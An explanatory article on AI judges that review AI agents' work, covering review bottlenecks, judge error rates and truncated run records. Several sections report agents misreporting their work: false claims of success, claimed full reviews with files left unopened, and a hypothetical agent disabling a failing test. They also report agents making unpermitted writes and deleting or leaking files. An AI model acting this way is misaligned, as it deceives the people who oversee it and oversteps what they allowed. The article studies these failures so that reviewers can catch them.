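# Using AI judges to review the work of AI agents

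## What it means to check an agent's work

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and changes files, pages or other state along the way. Nearly all agents today are large language models with tools attached. An AI judge is a trained model that examines an output and returns a score, a preference between candidates, or a verdict to accept or reject. Developers first used judges to compare chatbots and to supply feedback during training. Organisations now also use them to approve or block an agent's work before anyone has read it.

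AI judges filled a gap between two older methods. Human raters understand what a text means, but they are slow and disagree with each other. Automatic metrics instantly compare an output with a reference using a fixed formula, but someone has to be able to write that reference in advance. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes language models as a third option, because they can apply written criteria to open-ended work quickly and repeatedly. It adds that the usual setup, in which the judge reads a text and grades it, suits a single written answer but works less well for an agent's run.

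### A billing bug

Suppose a software company discovers that it charges customers twice when they upgrade their plan mid-month. An engineer gives the problem to a coding agent. The agent returns a pull request (a proposed code change that someone reviews before merging it into the main code), a log of the run, and a closing message: "Fixed the double charge on mid-month upgrades. All tests pass."

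The log is the agent's trajectory, the record of its actions, what it observed after each one and what it wrote along the way. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, distinguishes the trajectory from the outcome, which is the state the run leaves behind. In its example, a booking agent ends by reporting that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the database contains a reservation. For the billing bug, the outcome is what happens to the next customer who upgrades on the 14th. If the engineer had started five runs instead of one, she would also have to choose among five candidate outputs.

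The closing message is the quickest thing on her desk to read and the weakest evidence. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 work reports from logged sessions between developers and coding agents with the records of the runs that preceded them. In 162 of the reports, or 37.24%, at least one claim was contradicted or unsupported by the record. One unsupported sentence in a long report was enough to count, so this does not mean that 37% of the work was bad. But some of the cases closely resemble the billing bug. In one, a user reported missing database tables, and the agent added calls to create them and wrote that this "ensures tables exist". The routine behind those calls discarded every database command because each one began with a comment, so the edit did not fix the problem. The user found out by restarting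 the server and getting the same errors.

### Four questions for the reviewer

The engineer can check whether the change works by creating a test customer, upgrading the plan on the 14th and counting the charges. Running the existing test suite is a narrower check, since it covers only the cases somebody thought of. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, had four maintainers of three open-source projects review 296 agent-written patches. Most of the patches had passed the automated tests of SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real software issues. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of those that passed, even after METR adjusted for noise in their decisions. They objected to untidy code, breakage elsewhere in the project, and patches that did not solve the reported problem at all. The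 agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had no chance to respond to comments, as a human contributor would, so the result applies to first drafts from older models.

A change can also work and still not be what the engineer asked for. For example, the agent could stop the double charge by postponing every upgrade to the first of the next month, but then customers wouldn't get the upgrade when they bought it. Developers often complain about this kind of failure. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined the logs of 20,574 real coding sessions and identified 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or pushed back. The agent had broken an explicit instruction in 38.33% of these episodes, misread the developer's intent in 26.95%, and written faulty code in 17.82% (an episode could have more than one label). These figures probably understate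 the bugs, because they include only problems that developers noticed and wrote about, and a subtle bug is harder to spot than a broken instruction.

Checking an agent's work also means checking for side effects. While reproducing the problem, the agent might have charged a live card or emailed corrected invoices to real customers, and neither would show up in the code change. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measures such side effects with 201 office tasks in email, calendars and support tickets. Suppose the user asks for a reply to a customer's email, and the agent sends it but also comments on an internal incident ticket. The run will pass if the final state is checked only for the sent reply. The benchmark lists the writes that each request permits and compares every write in the trajectory with that list. Across eleven models, 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal also made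 a write outside the permitted set. A good part of these runs involved ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked a question first and any write counts as a violation. On the unambiguous tasks, the figure is 4.1%. The benchmark does not measure how much damage the unpermitted writes did.

For damage there are incident reports. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gathers 207 incidents and exploits in which agents overwrote, deleted or leaked files, and 42% of them involve harm outside the project. A reviewer of the code change would have no reason to look there. (A collection of incidents gives no rate, of course. Nobody files a report about the run where nothing happened.)

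The last question is whether other people or agents can maintain the result, and the evidence is mixed. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compared human and agent versions of the same functions that passed the same tests, then had an agent complete a further task on top of each version. The agent succeeded less often on agent-written code in 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, by as much as 13.1 percentage points. For bug fixes, such as the billing job, the average drop was about 4 points. The usual measures of code complexity did not explain the difference, but small changes in input validation and error handling explained it better. However, *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026) found that developers modify AI-generated files less often than human-written ones. This could mean that the code is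 stable, that few people use it, or that people have trouble understanding it, and the study does not rule out any of these explanations.

All of this applies beyond code. Anthropic's guide mentions Descript, a company whose agent edits video. Descript judges the agent by much the same criteria: don't break things, do what I asked, and do it well.

### Reading an answer and reviewing a run

When a chatbot answers a question about tax law, a reviewer only has to read the answer and look a few things up. An agent's run is much longer, and the part that matters may not be in the text.

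In *Graphectory Viewer* (2026), the raw logs of bug-fixing runs average 15,895 lines with one model and 144,587 with another. People who label such runs for research already use a model to help. In *SearchAuditor* (2026), failed search runs average 73.1 messages, and a language model first marked suspicious regions for the human annotators because reading each run unguided was "prohibitively slow". *Failure as a Process* (2026) covers 1,794 command-line runs with more than 63,000 steps in total. A model drafted the annotations, and two people then checked them.

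People can read an agent's log carefully and still disagree about where it went wrong. In *LongRCA Bench* (2026), computer-science students read failed runs to find the step where things first went wrong. When two students labelled the same run, they chose the same step in 40.3% of pairs and steps more than 20 apart in 38.1%. Finding the root of a failure is harder than judging whether a run failed, so this result doesn't set a limit on how well people can review agents' work in general. It is still a reason to be less confident in treating a person's reading of the log as the gold standard.

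Still, the log is worth having, because a simple comparison of its tool calls with the agent's final response can reveal skipped work that the response alone would not. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave twelve models file-review jobs, one of them a security audit of a billing service, and used the recorded tool calls to see which files each agent had opened. In 67.9% of runs the agent left at least one file unopened, although all the files fitted in the model's context window. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the agent's final response either claimed a full review or did not mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file.

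Other failures are hard to see even with the log, because the deciding fact is in a database, a repository or a running server. One agent studied by Yang and colleagues merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed its branch and reported "Done." It had pushed to the wrong repository, and the pull request the user cared about had not been updated. Another agent reported that a production system was "deployed and healthy" based on a health check that described an older version of the code. False claims of success are easier to measure in simulated customer service, where a database shows what happened. Advani (2026) found in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* that a little under half of the failed airline and retail runs ended with the agent claiming success. In telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could verify the state independently, the share was 3%. Advani cautions that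 one such setting cannot isolate the cause, but the result fits the idea that false claims of success are less common when someone else can check.

This gives three kinds of checker, which differ in what they can look at. A fixed-record judge, usually called LLM-as-a-judge, sees only the material it is given, which for the billing bug might be the request, the code change and the log. An evidence-gathering judge, usually called agent-as-a-judge, can open the repository, run a mid-month upgrade on a test account and inspect the invoice before deciding. An executable check is a program that decides by a fixed rule, such as a test that fails whenever the account shows two charges.

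### Two meanings of "the gap"

People who write about checking AI work often speak of a gap, and they mean one of two quite different things.

One problem with human review is a shortage of reviewer hours. In *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), which audits agents in industrial workflows, human reviewers needed about 8 to 12 minutes to check each trajectory, the record of one agent run. At ten minutes each, 1,000 runs take 167 hours, or roughly a month of one person's working time. A company whose agents produce 1,000 runs a week will be short of reviewers, however good they are.

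The other is the generation-verification gap, which concerns recognition. Say the company has an agent produce five candidate fixes for each of 100 bugs. For 90 of the bugs, at least one candidate is correct, but the judge picks a correct one for only 70. The gap is 20 percentage points, representing the 20 bugs for which the judge passed over a correct fix. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) defines the gap as Pass@K (the share of problems for which at least one of K candidates is correct) minus the success rate of the method that selects among them. A perfect checker would reduce it to zero. Lean, a program that checks formal mathematical proofs, comes close where it applies, but not every proof can be put through it, and billing requirements aren't written in it. Learned judges can be used almost anywhere, but Saad-Falcon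 and colleagues describe them as noisy and prone to accepting wrong answers.

The distinction matters when an organisation buys an AI judge. A fast judge ends the shortage of hours more or less by definition, since every output now gets a verdict, but its speed doesn't help with the recognition problem, which is whether those verdicts are any good.

### How much wrong work gets through

A judge's true positive rate is the share of correct outputs that it accepts, and its true negative rate is the share of wrong outputs that it rejects. "Positive" here means "correct", so a false positive, or false acceptance, is a wrong output that the judge accepts. To work out how much of the accepted work is wrong, an engineer needs both rates and also needs to know what share of the outputs was correct before the judge checked them.

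Write $p$ for the share of outputs that are correct, $t$ for the true positive rate and $n$ for the true negative rate. Accepted correct outputs make up $pt$ of the total, and accepted wrong outputs make up $(1-p)(1-n)$. So

$$\text{share of accepted outputs that are wrong} = \frac{(1-p)(1-n)}{pt + (1-p)(1-n)}$$

Take 1,000 outputs, of which 800 are correct, and a judge with a true positive rate of 0.9 and a true negative rate of 0.7:

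| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| Wrong | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Total | 780 | 220 | 1,000 |

Of the 780 outputs that the judge passes, 60 (7.7%) are wrong, compared with 20% of all outputs before the check, so the judge is useful. But it also rejects 80 good outputs, more than a third of its rejections, and someone has to reread those or pay for new runs.

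A single accuracy figure leaves out most of this. The judge returns the right verdict 860 times in 1,000, so a vendor could advertise 86% accuracy. A judge that accepts everything would score 80% on the same outputs and catch no errors. The two rates also affect the accepted work unequally. Raising the true positive rate from 0.9 to a perfect 1.0 only lowers the share of accepted work that is wrong from 7.7% to 7.0%, whereas raising the true negative rate from 0.7 to 0.9 lowers it to 2.7%.

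The same judge looks much worse on harder tasks. If only half of the outputs are correct, it accepts 450 correct outputs and 150 wrong ones, so a quarter of what it accepts is wrong even though both of its rates are unchanged. In practice the rates might well change too, because a judge that catches crude billing errors can miss subtle ones.

All of this assumes that someone knows which outputs are correct. Evaluators usually score the judge against a reference label, which is a verdict from human experts, but experts also make mistakes. As a baseline, METR mixed human-written patches into its maintainers' review queue that the projects had already merged years earlier. The maintainers accepted about 68% of them. If the original merge is treated as the right answer, experienced people reviewing code in their own projects had a true positive rate of about 0.68, though they worked without their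 usual automated tools.

Finally, the number of errors the judge misses grows with volume. If the agents go from 1,000 outputs to 3,000 and nothing else changes, the judge passes 180 wrong outputs instead of 60. The error share stays at 7.7%, so a manager who watches only the percentage won't see that three times as many faulty changes are reaching the billing system. The judge would need a true negative rate of 0.9 to hold the number at 60.

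## How far agent output has outgrown human review

Between early 2025 and April 2026, the number of pull requests at one mid-sized software company grew by a factor of 3.1. The number of developers reviewing them grew by a factor of only 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happened and what the company did with the work its reviewers couldn't handle.

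### A company that set out to double its output

The company sells customer-support software to other businesses. In June 2025 its chief technology officer gave the engineers twelve months to double their productivity by using AI, and chose merged pull requests per engineer per month as the measure. The company paid for AI coding tools with no cap on seats or usage. Its developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and later Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The study's records of tool use and code changes run from January 2024 to April 2026 and cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests.

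He and colleagues compared each developer's monthly output before and after that person started using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use had not changed. Simply comparing users with non-users would have overstated AI's effect, because early adopters were already producing far more than their coworkers. By this method, called a staggered difference-in-differences design because people start at different times, AI had raised a developer's output about 1.46 times by April 2026. The raw average rose more, from 21.2 to 44.3 pull requests a month, because it also includes the effects of other changes at the company. Stricter versions of the comparison give a smaller effect of adoption, and one of them is not statistically significant. This uncertainty hardly matters for reviewers, who had to handle the extra pull requests whatever the cause.

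The developers don't seem to have split the same work into smaller pull requests, which would have been the easiest way to game the public target for merging more of them. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and each reviewer had twice as many to review. By the end of the period, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written changes.

### Fewer comments, more silent approvals

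The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Over the same period, the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%, passing the human share within months of the announcement. Human reviewers also left written comments less often, on 39% of pull requests at the start and 21% at the end, while the share they approved without comment stayed at around half.

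These percentages apply to a total that was growing quickly, so it helps to turn them into counts. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 in April 2026:

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| An AI tool reviewed it (overlaps with the rows above) | 19 | 260 |

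The counts are approximate because they come from applying rounded percentages to the growth in volume, but they show that people commented on more pull requests than before. The increase, from 39 to 65, is close to the growth in the number of reviewers, and the median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout. So each person did roughly as much detailed review as before. The rest of the growth was in silent approvals, which about doubled for the median reviewer, and in changes that no person looked at, which grew about ninefold.

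A reviewer who approves a change without comment may still have read it closely. But reviewers are unlikely to have read twice as many pull requests, most of them longer than before, with the same attention. These trends also come from a single company with no comparison group, so they show what changed as AI use rose, but not how much of the change AI caused.

He and colleagues found a similar pattern in waiting times. They tracked the 90th percentile of cycle time, the time within which nine in ten pull requests go from first commit to merge. It climbed to about 66 hours in 2025, then fell in early 2026 because the company was sending fewer changes through detailed human review. Late in the period, the company also began approving some changes automatically after an AI review. Human reviewers had not caught up. For pull requests that received a human comment, the figure rose from about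 63 hours before the surge to a peak of about 114, and it was still around 73 in 2026.

AI-labelled pull requests took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than the same author's other pull requests in the same month, controlling for size. They also drew about 9% more human comments but no more rounds of revision. He and colleagues interpret this as reviewers engaging more with the changes rather than authors having to redo more work. However, the company decides which pull requests get the label, and AI-written changes may be more complex in ways that their length does not capture.

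### Did quality suffer?

The share of the company's pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, declined slightly. A developer's share of reverts also did not rise after that developer started using AI. Both would be expected to rise if thinner review let more faulty code through.

He and colleagues also checked whether authors later had to repair their work. Within seven days of merging an AI-labelled change, authors opened a bug fix in the same repository 5.3 percentage points more often than after other changes. They also opened new-feature pull requests 4.8 points more often, so they were busier in general. He and colleagues put the difference between the two effects at 0.3 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

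This is decent evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, which is all He and colleagues claim. Reverts miss many problems because somebody has to notice the problem, trace it to a particular change and decide to undo that change instead of patching it. Suppose the agent's fix for the billing bug stops the double charge but rounds some invoices down by a cent. Customers won't complain, and by the time an accountant notices, other code will depend on the change, so an engineer will patch it. Code that works but is hard to maintain doesn't cause reverts either. If the agent emailed real customers during its run, there is nothing in the repository to revert.

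Many of the least-reviewed changes also had only a few months to go wrong, because the share of AI-written changes rose most steeply after November 2025 and the data end in April 2026. The share of reverts can fall even while reverts increase, if the total number of pull requests grows faster. Here, reverts per developer rose by a factor of 1.4, while all pull requests per developer rose by a factor of 1.8.

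Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6 times, faster than pull requests overall, but this increase is harder to interpret. Developers may have been clearing a backlog of old bugs or repairing new ones that AI had introduced, and He and colleagues had no issue-tracker data to tell which. They also sorted pull requests partly by title, and AI tools write more regular titles than people do, so some of the increase may only reflect fixes becoming easier to recognise.

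Even taken at face value, the flat revert rate has two possible explanations. AI reviewers may have caught the defects that people used to catch, or people may never have caught many of the defects that lead to reverts, in which case less human review would do little visible harm. The revert rate isn't enough to tell which is true. To find out, a company deciding how much to rely on AI judges would have to trace each production incident to the change that caused it and check who or what had reviewed that change.

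### The same pressure at 700 companies

He and his colleagues describe their company as a near-best case for AI, with generous budgets and many new repositories, so its threefold growth is probably not typical. Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard University studied a much broader sample using data from Jellyfish, a company that sells analytics on engineering teams. The data cover 300 million work events, such as commits (saved sets of code changes) and pull requests, from more than 700,000 employees at over 700 software companies between 2021 and March 2026. According to TecnoAndroid's *Agenti AI di programmazione, Harvard*, they dated each company's adoption of AI from direct measures of use and activity on GitHub, the code-hosting site, then compared companies using a difference-in-differences method.

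After companies adopted agents, lines of code rose by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. But the companies did not complete significantly more of the tasks and product features they track in systems such as Jira. The tasks did not become larger or more complex either, according to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*.

Meanwhile, review slowed down. TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* reports that the average time from submitting a pull request to merging it rose 49%, from 7.03 to 10.48 days. Reviewers wrote 35% more comments per pull request, and the share of pull requests they sent back for changes nearly doubled. Companies responded by putting more people on review, increasing the share of employees doing it by 14%.

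Pull requests rose 23% and reviewers 14%, so each reviewer has only about 8% more pull requests to handle, yet the time to merge grew by half. The extra volume alone can't explain a delay that large. Comments and requested changes also rose, which suggests that each pull request now takes more work. But the time to merge includes time when nobody is looking at the code, so the 3.45 extra days were not all spent reviewing.

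The reviewers in this sample seem to have pushed back harder, while those at the company He and colleagues studied increasingly approved pull requests without comment. Perhaps a company can review pull requests more thoroughly when their number grows by 23%, but has to skip some checks when it triples. The two studies measure different things at different companies, so this is a guess.

AI also does less of the reviewing across the larger sample. By March 2026, 80% of the companies used some form of AI review, but AI wrote only about 23% of review comments. Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software* (2026) reports that AI took part in 10.8% of pull requests, although UA.News describes the same number as the share of pull requests that agents were responsible for. If Infobae's description is right, the share is far below the 84% at the company with the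 doubling target.

The lack of an increase in finished software may not be permanent. By the end of the data, 95% of the companies had adopted agents, which left few non-adopters to compare them with, and many were still working out how to use them. Chen and Stratton think that much of the bottleneck could shrink if AI-written code improves enough to need less manual review, but according to Infobae their data don't yet show this happening. The slowdown in review may also be fairly new. When Jellyfish presented an earlier version of the study, based on 100,000 engineers at 500 companies, it reported that pull requests were moving through faster, although it still found no significant increase in features shipped.

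In a GitLab survey of 1,528 software professionals, 85% agreed that AI had moved the bottleneck from writing code to reviewing and validating it, according to IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?*. GitLab sells a platform for developing and deploying software, so it has an interest in that answer.

### How much of the extra code reaches users

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) follows the extra code further, to the release of new software versions. It combines public GitHub activity with Microsoft's records of which AI tools people used, covering more than 100,000 developers. Because so many developers now use AI privately, a control group of current developers with no recorded AI use would include some who do use it. The study therefore matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same calendar week one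 year earlier.

The study distinguishes three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as a developer types; interactive agents, which work alongside the developer; and autonomous agents, which take a task and work on it alone. Autocomplete raised the number of commits by about 40%. Adding interactive agents brought the increase to about 140%, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180%.

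The gains shrink at each step towards a finished product. With all three generations in use, developers produced 17.3 times as many lines of code, 2.8 times as many commits and 2.5 times as many pull requests. They worked on 1.5 times as many projects and made 1.3 times as many releases.

Demirer and colleagues explain this with the idea of a weak link. If a product needs both code and human effort, and people have no more hours than before, extra code soon stops helping. They measure the strength of this effect with the elasticity of substitution, which is how easily one input can replace another. At zero, the two inputs would be useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. They estimate it at 0.25, which means that if AI output becomes 10% cheaper relative to human effort, producers increase the ratio of AI output to human effort by only about 2.5%.

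A small example shows how much this limits the gains. Let $C$ be the amount of code, $H$ the human effort that goes into reviewing and releasing it, and $Y$ the finished software. With an elasticity of 0.25 and equal weight on both inputs, the standard formula is

$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\,C^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

Start with $C = H = 1$, which gives $Y = 1$. Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises $Y$ to 1.21. Unlimited code raises it only to 1.26. From there the only way to get more finished software is to increase $H$, and doubling $H$ doubles the output. (The equal weights are just for illustration. In the model of Demirer and colleagues, a formula of this type applies at each stage of production, so the losses add up along the way.)

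This makes a strong case for automating review if the estimate reflects a bottleneck in human review. But Demirer and colleagues did not observe anyone reviewing code. They inferred the elasticity from how quickly the gains shrink between writing and releasing code, so anything else that shrinks the gains, possibly including wordier code from AI tools, would also lower the estimate. DX's *Five studies that are changing how I think about AI* adds that the losses could reflect either a basic limit of software engineering or organisations that have not yet adapted their processes to agents. In the second case, the elasticity would rise as they adapt.

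### Is review the real constraint?

Review is only one of the places where a change can wait. Many teams collect changes into a batch and deploy them together, say every second Thursday. If a reviewer approves a billing fix on Monday instead of Wednesday, customers still get it on Thursday. More code also makes the batches larger and more likely to fail. If each change has a 3% chance of breaking the release, a batch of 10 will fail about 26% of the time and a batch of 30 about 60%. By this reasoning, a company that speeds up review will have a longer queue for deployment.

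Vendors of deployment tools have an interest in this explanation, just as vendors of AI review have an interest in the other. There is some evidence of problems at this end of the process. CircleCI, which sells software for automatically building, testing and deploying code, analysed 28 million automated runs, and O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck* summarises the results. The number of runs rose by 59%, but for the median team, activity on the main branch (the shared version of the code from which teams usually release) fell by 7%. The share of builds that succeeded dropped to 70.8%, a five-year low. More reviewer time would not fix failing builds. But slow review could also explain the fall in activity on the main branch, because changes normally have to pass review before they get there.

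The evidence supports the claim that review delays merging. Batched deployment can't easily explain the delays that Chen and Stratton found, because they measured only the time until developers merged the pull request, which happens before deployment. A deployment schedule also wouldn't make reviewers write more comments or send more changes back. In the data from He and colleagues, too, most of the extra delay for AI-labelled changes came between the first human review and the merge.

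The objection weakens the figures on releases more. A team that releases once a month will have twelve releases a year whether each contains 20 changes or 60. Some of the drop from 180% to 30% could therefore be due to larger releases rather than code being held up. Two findings suggest that larger releases don't explain the whole drop. Chen and Stratton counted completed tasks and features, which don't depend on how a team groups changes into releases, and found no significant increase. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new apps had grown in four large marketplaces for apps and other software, but their total use in the first three months after launch had not. The new apps may be poor, or people may just take time to find them.

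The constraint may also come before coding, when teams decide what to build. The newsletter AI as Normal Technology describes software work as a sandwich: deciding what to build, building it, and delivering it. AI speeds up the middle layer, but the outer two are hard to automate, and better models alone won't change that. Jellyfish suggests other reasons why features hadn't increased. Teams may spend the time they save on testing and old technical problems, or may keep AI away from their most important work out of caution.

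The evidence suggests that human review limits how fast agent-written code gets merged, but it is much less clear whether faster review would produce more finished software. The company that He and colleagues studied comes closest to testing this. It let many changes bypass human review and merged far more than before, but the researchers had no release records or issue-tracker data, so how much the additional changes achieved is unknown. A senior engineer quoted in *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code*, a French article on Chen and Stratton's study, says that there is only ever one bottleneck at a time and that speeding up coding moves it elsewhere. Speeding up review with AI judges would presumably move it again.

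How far agent output has outgrown human review also depends on who is doing the work. In *Agentic Code Review*, Osmani (2026) argues that someone coding alone on a project with no users yet needs to approach review very differently from a team maintaining a decade-old application. Volunteers who maintain open-source projects may be the worst affected, because strangers can send them as much code as they like. Scientific American mentions that some projects report a rise in low-quality AI submissions that take up their core developers' time, but it gives no rate.

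### Outside software

Somebody also has to check the text, images and research that agents and chatbots produce, but there is much less evidence that these reviewers are overloaded. Demirer and colleagues cite two studies of other markets. Reimers and Waldfogel found that language models tripled the number of new books released on Amazon between 2022 and 2025 while average quality declined. Goldberg and Lam found that a large increase in supply on a stock image marketplace crowded out existing sellers. Both studies measure production rather than review. On Amazon, mostly buyers sort good books from bad, and they have no review queue where a researcher could measure delays.

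A person needs about ten minutes to check an agent's run in an industrial workflow, but we cannot tell from that figure whether reviewers are falling behind. To find out for scientific peer review, an editor would need to know how many manuscripts arrive each year, how many referees are available, and how closely they read. A rise in submissions alone would not be enough evidence, because journals can reject more papers without sending them to referees. Counts of bug reports and mathematical proofs are not enough either, because review times vary widely. A security team could get ten times as many reports and close most of them in a minute each, while one long proof could occupy a specialist for months.

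The numbers may also be different in these fields. Software companies log nearly every step of a review, can run tests before anyone reads the code, and can undo most changes afterwards. A journal has less of this to rely on when its referees are short of time. But Demirer and colleagues warn against extending their estimates to other domains, noting that software is by far the most advanced application of generative AI to date. Reviewers in other fields may therefore not have faced as large an increase in output.

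## Judges that read a fixed record

A fixed-record judge, which sees only the material someone gives it, is the simplest substitute for a human reviewer. The approach goes back to MT-Bench (2023), in which Zheng and colleagues found that strong models agreed with human raters about chatbot answers nearly as often as the raters agreed with each other. An agent's run is harder to judge this way because someone must first choose which parts of it the judge will see.

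### One judgment, step by step

Suppose the engineer with the billing bug wants a judge's opinion before she reads the agent's pull request. Her software combines her request, the code change, some or all of the log, and the agent's closing message into one long text for the judge to read. If nobody tested a mid-month upgrade, the judge can only guess from the code what would happen.

The software then adds instructions, which can be a single question, such as whether the change fixes the double charge, or a rubric (a written list of criteria). *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) compared four general-purpose language models with 14 "decision models", which return a probability without writing any text, using the same rubric for all of them. The rubric puts correctness first, then explicit instructions, then helpfulness, and adds: "Do not reward length, formatting or a confident tone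 by themselves."

The model can also reason before it answers, which helps a lot on hard questions. JudgeBench consists of pairs of answers to questions in maths, logic, coding and general knowledge, with one correct answer in each pair. On 350 of these pairs, GPT-5.6 picked the correct answer 84.4% of the time without reasoning and 93.1% with it. A much smaller model, Qwen3.5-4B, improved from 65.6% to 84.0%.

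A judge's reasoning can look thorough and still miss the problem. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) describes a customer-support run in which the agent ended its reply by claiming that it had also cancelled a subscription. No subscription appears in the record. The judge went through all six steps of the run, concluded that the agent had followed the procedure correctly, and accepted the run with a stated confidence of 0.92.

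The last step is the verdict, usually a short structured answer such as "accept" with a probability of 0.8. The engineer's software compares that number with a threshold. A higher threshold rejects more wrong work but also more correct work. Changing the threshold doesn't make the judge better at telling the two apart.

### Scores, comparisons and checklists

In a pairwise comparison, the judge sees two candidates and picks the better one. This is useful when the engineer has several patches to choose from, but it doesn't show whether the winner is any good. The judge picks a winner even if both patches still charge the customer twice.

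A single score avoids this problem because it can be compared with a fixed standard, but the scale has to be fine enough to separate the answers. Subramanian had judges score 16 answers to the same prompt and checked whether the top-scoring answer was correct. On a scale of 1 to 6, an average of 10 to 15 of the 16 answers tied for first, and Claude Opus 5.5 ended up with a correct answer for 67.3% of prompts. On a scale of 1 to 100, it did so for 90.7%.

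With a rubric, the judge can also answer each criterion separately. For the billing bug, it might check whether a mid-month upgrade produces exactly one charge, whether the upgrade takes effect immediately, and whether the agent contacted any real customers. Separate answers show the engineer where to look, but they don't always make the judge more accurate. Checklists raised the accuracy of four weaker decision models by 8 to 17 percentage points on LLMBar, a test of instruction-following. Only one of the five strongest models gained significantly, by 6.9 points on one of five benchmarks. A checklist also can't make up for material the judge doesn't have.

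Giving the judge a correct answer to compare with helps more when only one answer is correct. With reference answers written by GPT-5.6, 11 of the 14 decision models scored between 90.3% and 93.4% on JudgeBench, about as well as the best reasoning judges. But on tasks with precise formatting instructions, where many different responses can be right, a small decision model called Kev-4B picked the best of four responses only 28% of the time with a reference, compared with 50% with a checklist. Guessing would give 25%. Bug fixes are often more like these formatting tasks, since many different patches can stop a double charge.

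### Prompted and trained judges

The simplest way to get a judge is to prompt a general-purpose model. Developers can also train a model specifically for judging, for example on a large set of human preferences. Decision models fall between these two options, because their developers train them to answer yes/no and multiple-choice questions in general rather than to judge AI outputs.

Kev-4B's base model is public, so the effect of such training can be measured. Training raised accuracy on LLMBar by 21.9 points and made the model's probabilities much more reliable. But Subramanian also prompted Qwen3.5-4B, an ordinary chat model built from the same base, and on four of five benchmarks found no significant difference between it and Kev-4B with a checklist. When allowed to reason first, Qwen3.5-4B beat Kev-4B by 15.7 points on JudgeBench, but it took about two minutes per judgment on a laptop,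 while Kev-4B took under a second.

The main benefits of this kind of training are therefore speed and usable probabilities, while reasoning improves accuracy on hard questions. Larger decision models follow the same pattern. The best of them, d1-ultra, scored 84.6% on JudgeBench, which matches GPT-5.6 without reasoning but is well below GPT-5.6 with reasoning.

### Cutting a run down to size

The log of a single bug-fixing run can exceed 100,000 lines, so developers usually shorten it. For a test on web agents, Subramanian kept the address and action of every step, cut the agent's reasoning to 400 characters per step, cut the text of the final page to 12,000 characters, and left out all screenshots.

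Each way of shortening a record can hide something different. For the billing bug:

| What the judge sees | What it could miss |
|---|---|
| The request and the closing message | The agent never tried a mid-month upgrade |
| The code change | The agent charged a live card while reproducing the bug |
| The last 200 lines of the log | The agent switched off a failing test before reporting that all tests pass |
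| The first 400 characters of reasoning at each step | Further on, the agent wrote that the test account was locked, so it would use a real customer's |
| Every tenth screenshot | A pop-up confirmed that corrected invoices had gone out to customers |
| The top of the final invoice page | The second charge is further down |

The alternative is to send the judge the entire run, as *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did with agents operating a desktop computer. This put up to hundreds of screenshots in a single request of about 500 megabytes. Only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models could handle this. Claude, Gemini and open models returned errors about request size, image count or context window.

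Even when a long record fits in the judge's context, the judge may use it poorly. On pairs of answers about long documents, Kev-4B's accuracy fell from 78.0% with about 4,000 tokens of context (a token is a word or part of one) to 56.1% with 32,000. The accuracy of GPT-5.6 without reasoning fell only from 83.1% to 80.5%. Each length had only 40 to 60 pairs, so small differences mean little, but Kev-4B's drop is large.

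### What the final reply leaves out

The most drastic way to shorten the record is to show the judge only the request and the final reply. Mohammadi tested this on a simulated support desk, where the agent must verify the customer, look up the order, read the policy and check eligibility before issuing a refund. The test set has 100 correct runs and 300 faulty ones. Each faulty run is a copy of a correct run with one fault inserted, such as a skipped eligibility check.

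In 200 of the faulty runs, the final reply is identical to the one in the correct original, so a judge that reads only the reply cannot tell them apart. The judge, a model with 14 billion parameters, still flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, depending on the type. But it also flagged correct runs, including 13 of 17 correct full-price refunds, so it was flagging many refunds whether or not anything was wrong with them.

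To correct for false alarms, Mohammadi takes the share of faulty runs that the judge flags and subtracts the share it flags among the correct runs they were made from. The result was zero for all four types of fault that leave the reply unchanged. A smaller judge with 8 billion parameters caught 99% of the faults, but only because it flagged 397 of the 400 runs.

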